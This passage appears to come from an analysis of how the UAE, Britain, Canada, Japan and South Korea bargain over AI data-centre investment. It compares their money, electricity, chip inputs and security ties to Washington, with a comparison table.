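Hosts could also gain by cooperating. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, and that on AI they should avoid having to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. This would be difficult because hosts compete for projects. Norway gained a Microsoft project while Britain was losing one, and Malaysia attracted OpenAI while Korea waited. If several countries agreed on a minimum demand, such as reserved computing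 time for hospitals, companies would find it harder to play them off against one another, but a country with cheap power would have good reason to make its own deal.

### The four countries and the UAE

| | UAE | Britain | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Very large state funds | Wants American capital | Large pension funds, Emirati pledge | Large, but $550 billion pledged | Large companies, but $350 billion pledged |
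| Power | Plentiful, with a risk of attack | Expensive, with long waits | Cheap hydropower, rationed by provinces | Mostly imported fuel | Mostly imported fuel |
| Alternatives to American partners | Weak Chinese offer, now mostly given up | Few large ones | Emirati capital, small public programme | Subsidised domestic clouds | Domestic operators and models |
| Scarce inputs for AI chips | None | Arm's designs, under Japanese ownership | None comparable | Materials and equipment | HBM |
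| Ties to Washington | Defence partner, helped in the war with Iran | Close ally | Close ally and neighbour | Treaty ally, hosts American troops | Treaty ally, hosts American troops |

The UAE's clearest advantage is money that its rulers can commit quickly. Its $1.4 trillion pledge is more than two and a half times its annual GDP, while Japan's pledge is roughly 13 percent of GDP and South Korea's 19 percent. The Emirati figure is the least believable of the three, but a smaller sum delivered on time helped secure the first chip licences. Japanese and Korean ministers have to explain such spending to a parliament, which slows them down but sometimes helps them refuse.

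The UAE could offer more in electricity supply than Britain, Japan and Korea until the war. Canada might now offer a better combination of price and safety, if its provinces were willing to release more electricity. All five countries compete mainly with American companies' own sites, and a host's electricity matters less whenever a large plant opens in Texas or Ohio.

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the UAE all lack a good substitute for American AI chips. South Korea and Japan come closest to bargaining as equals because American chip designers also depend on them. The UAE had nothing comparable, which helps explain why it had to give up its Chinese suppliers before it got what it wanted. Yet neither South Korea nor Japan has visibly used its scarce products to get better terms on data centres. Their companies sell these products to the same customers every month, and both countries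 rely on the United States for protection.

That reliance also makes their support harder to bargain with. Japan hosts about 54,000 American troops and South Korea about 28,500 under treaties that are more than 65 years old, so Washington largely takes their cooperation for granted. Emirati help against Iran was new and came during a war, and the UAE won an upgrade to an export group that Japan and South Korea had been in all along.
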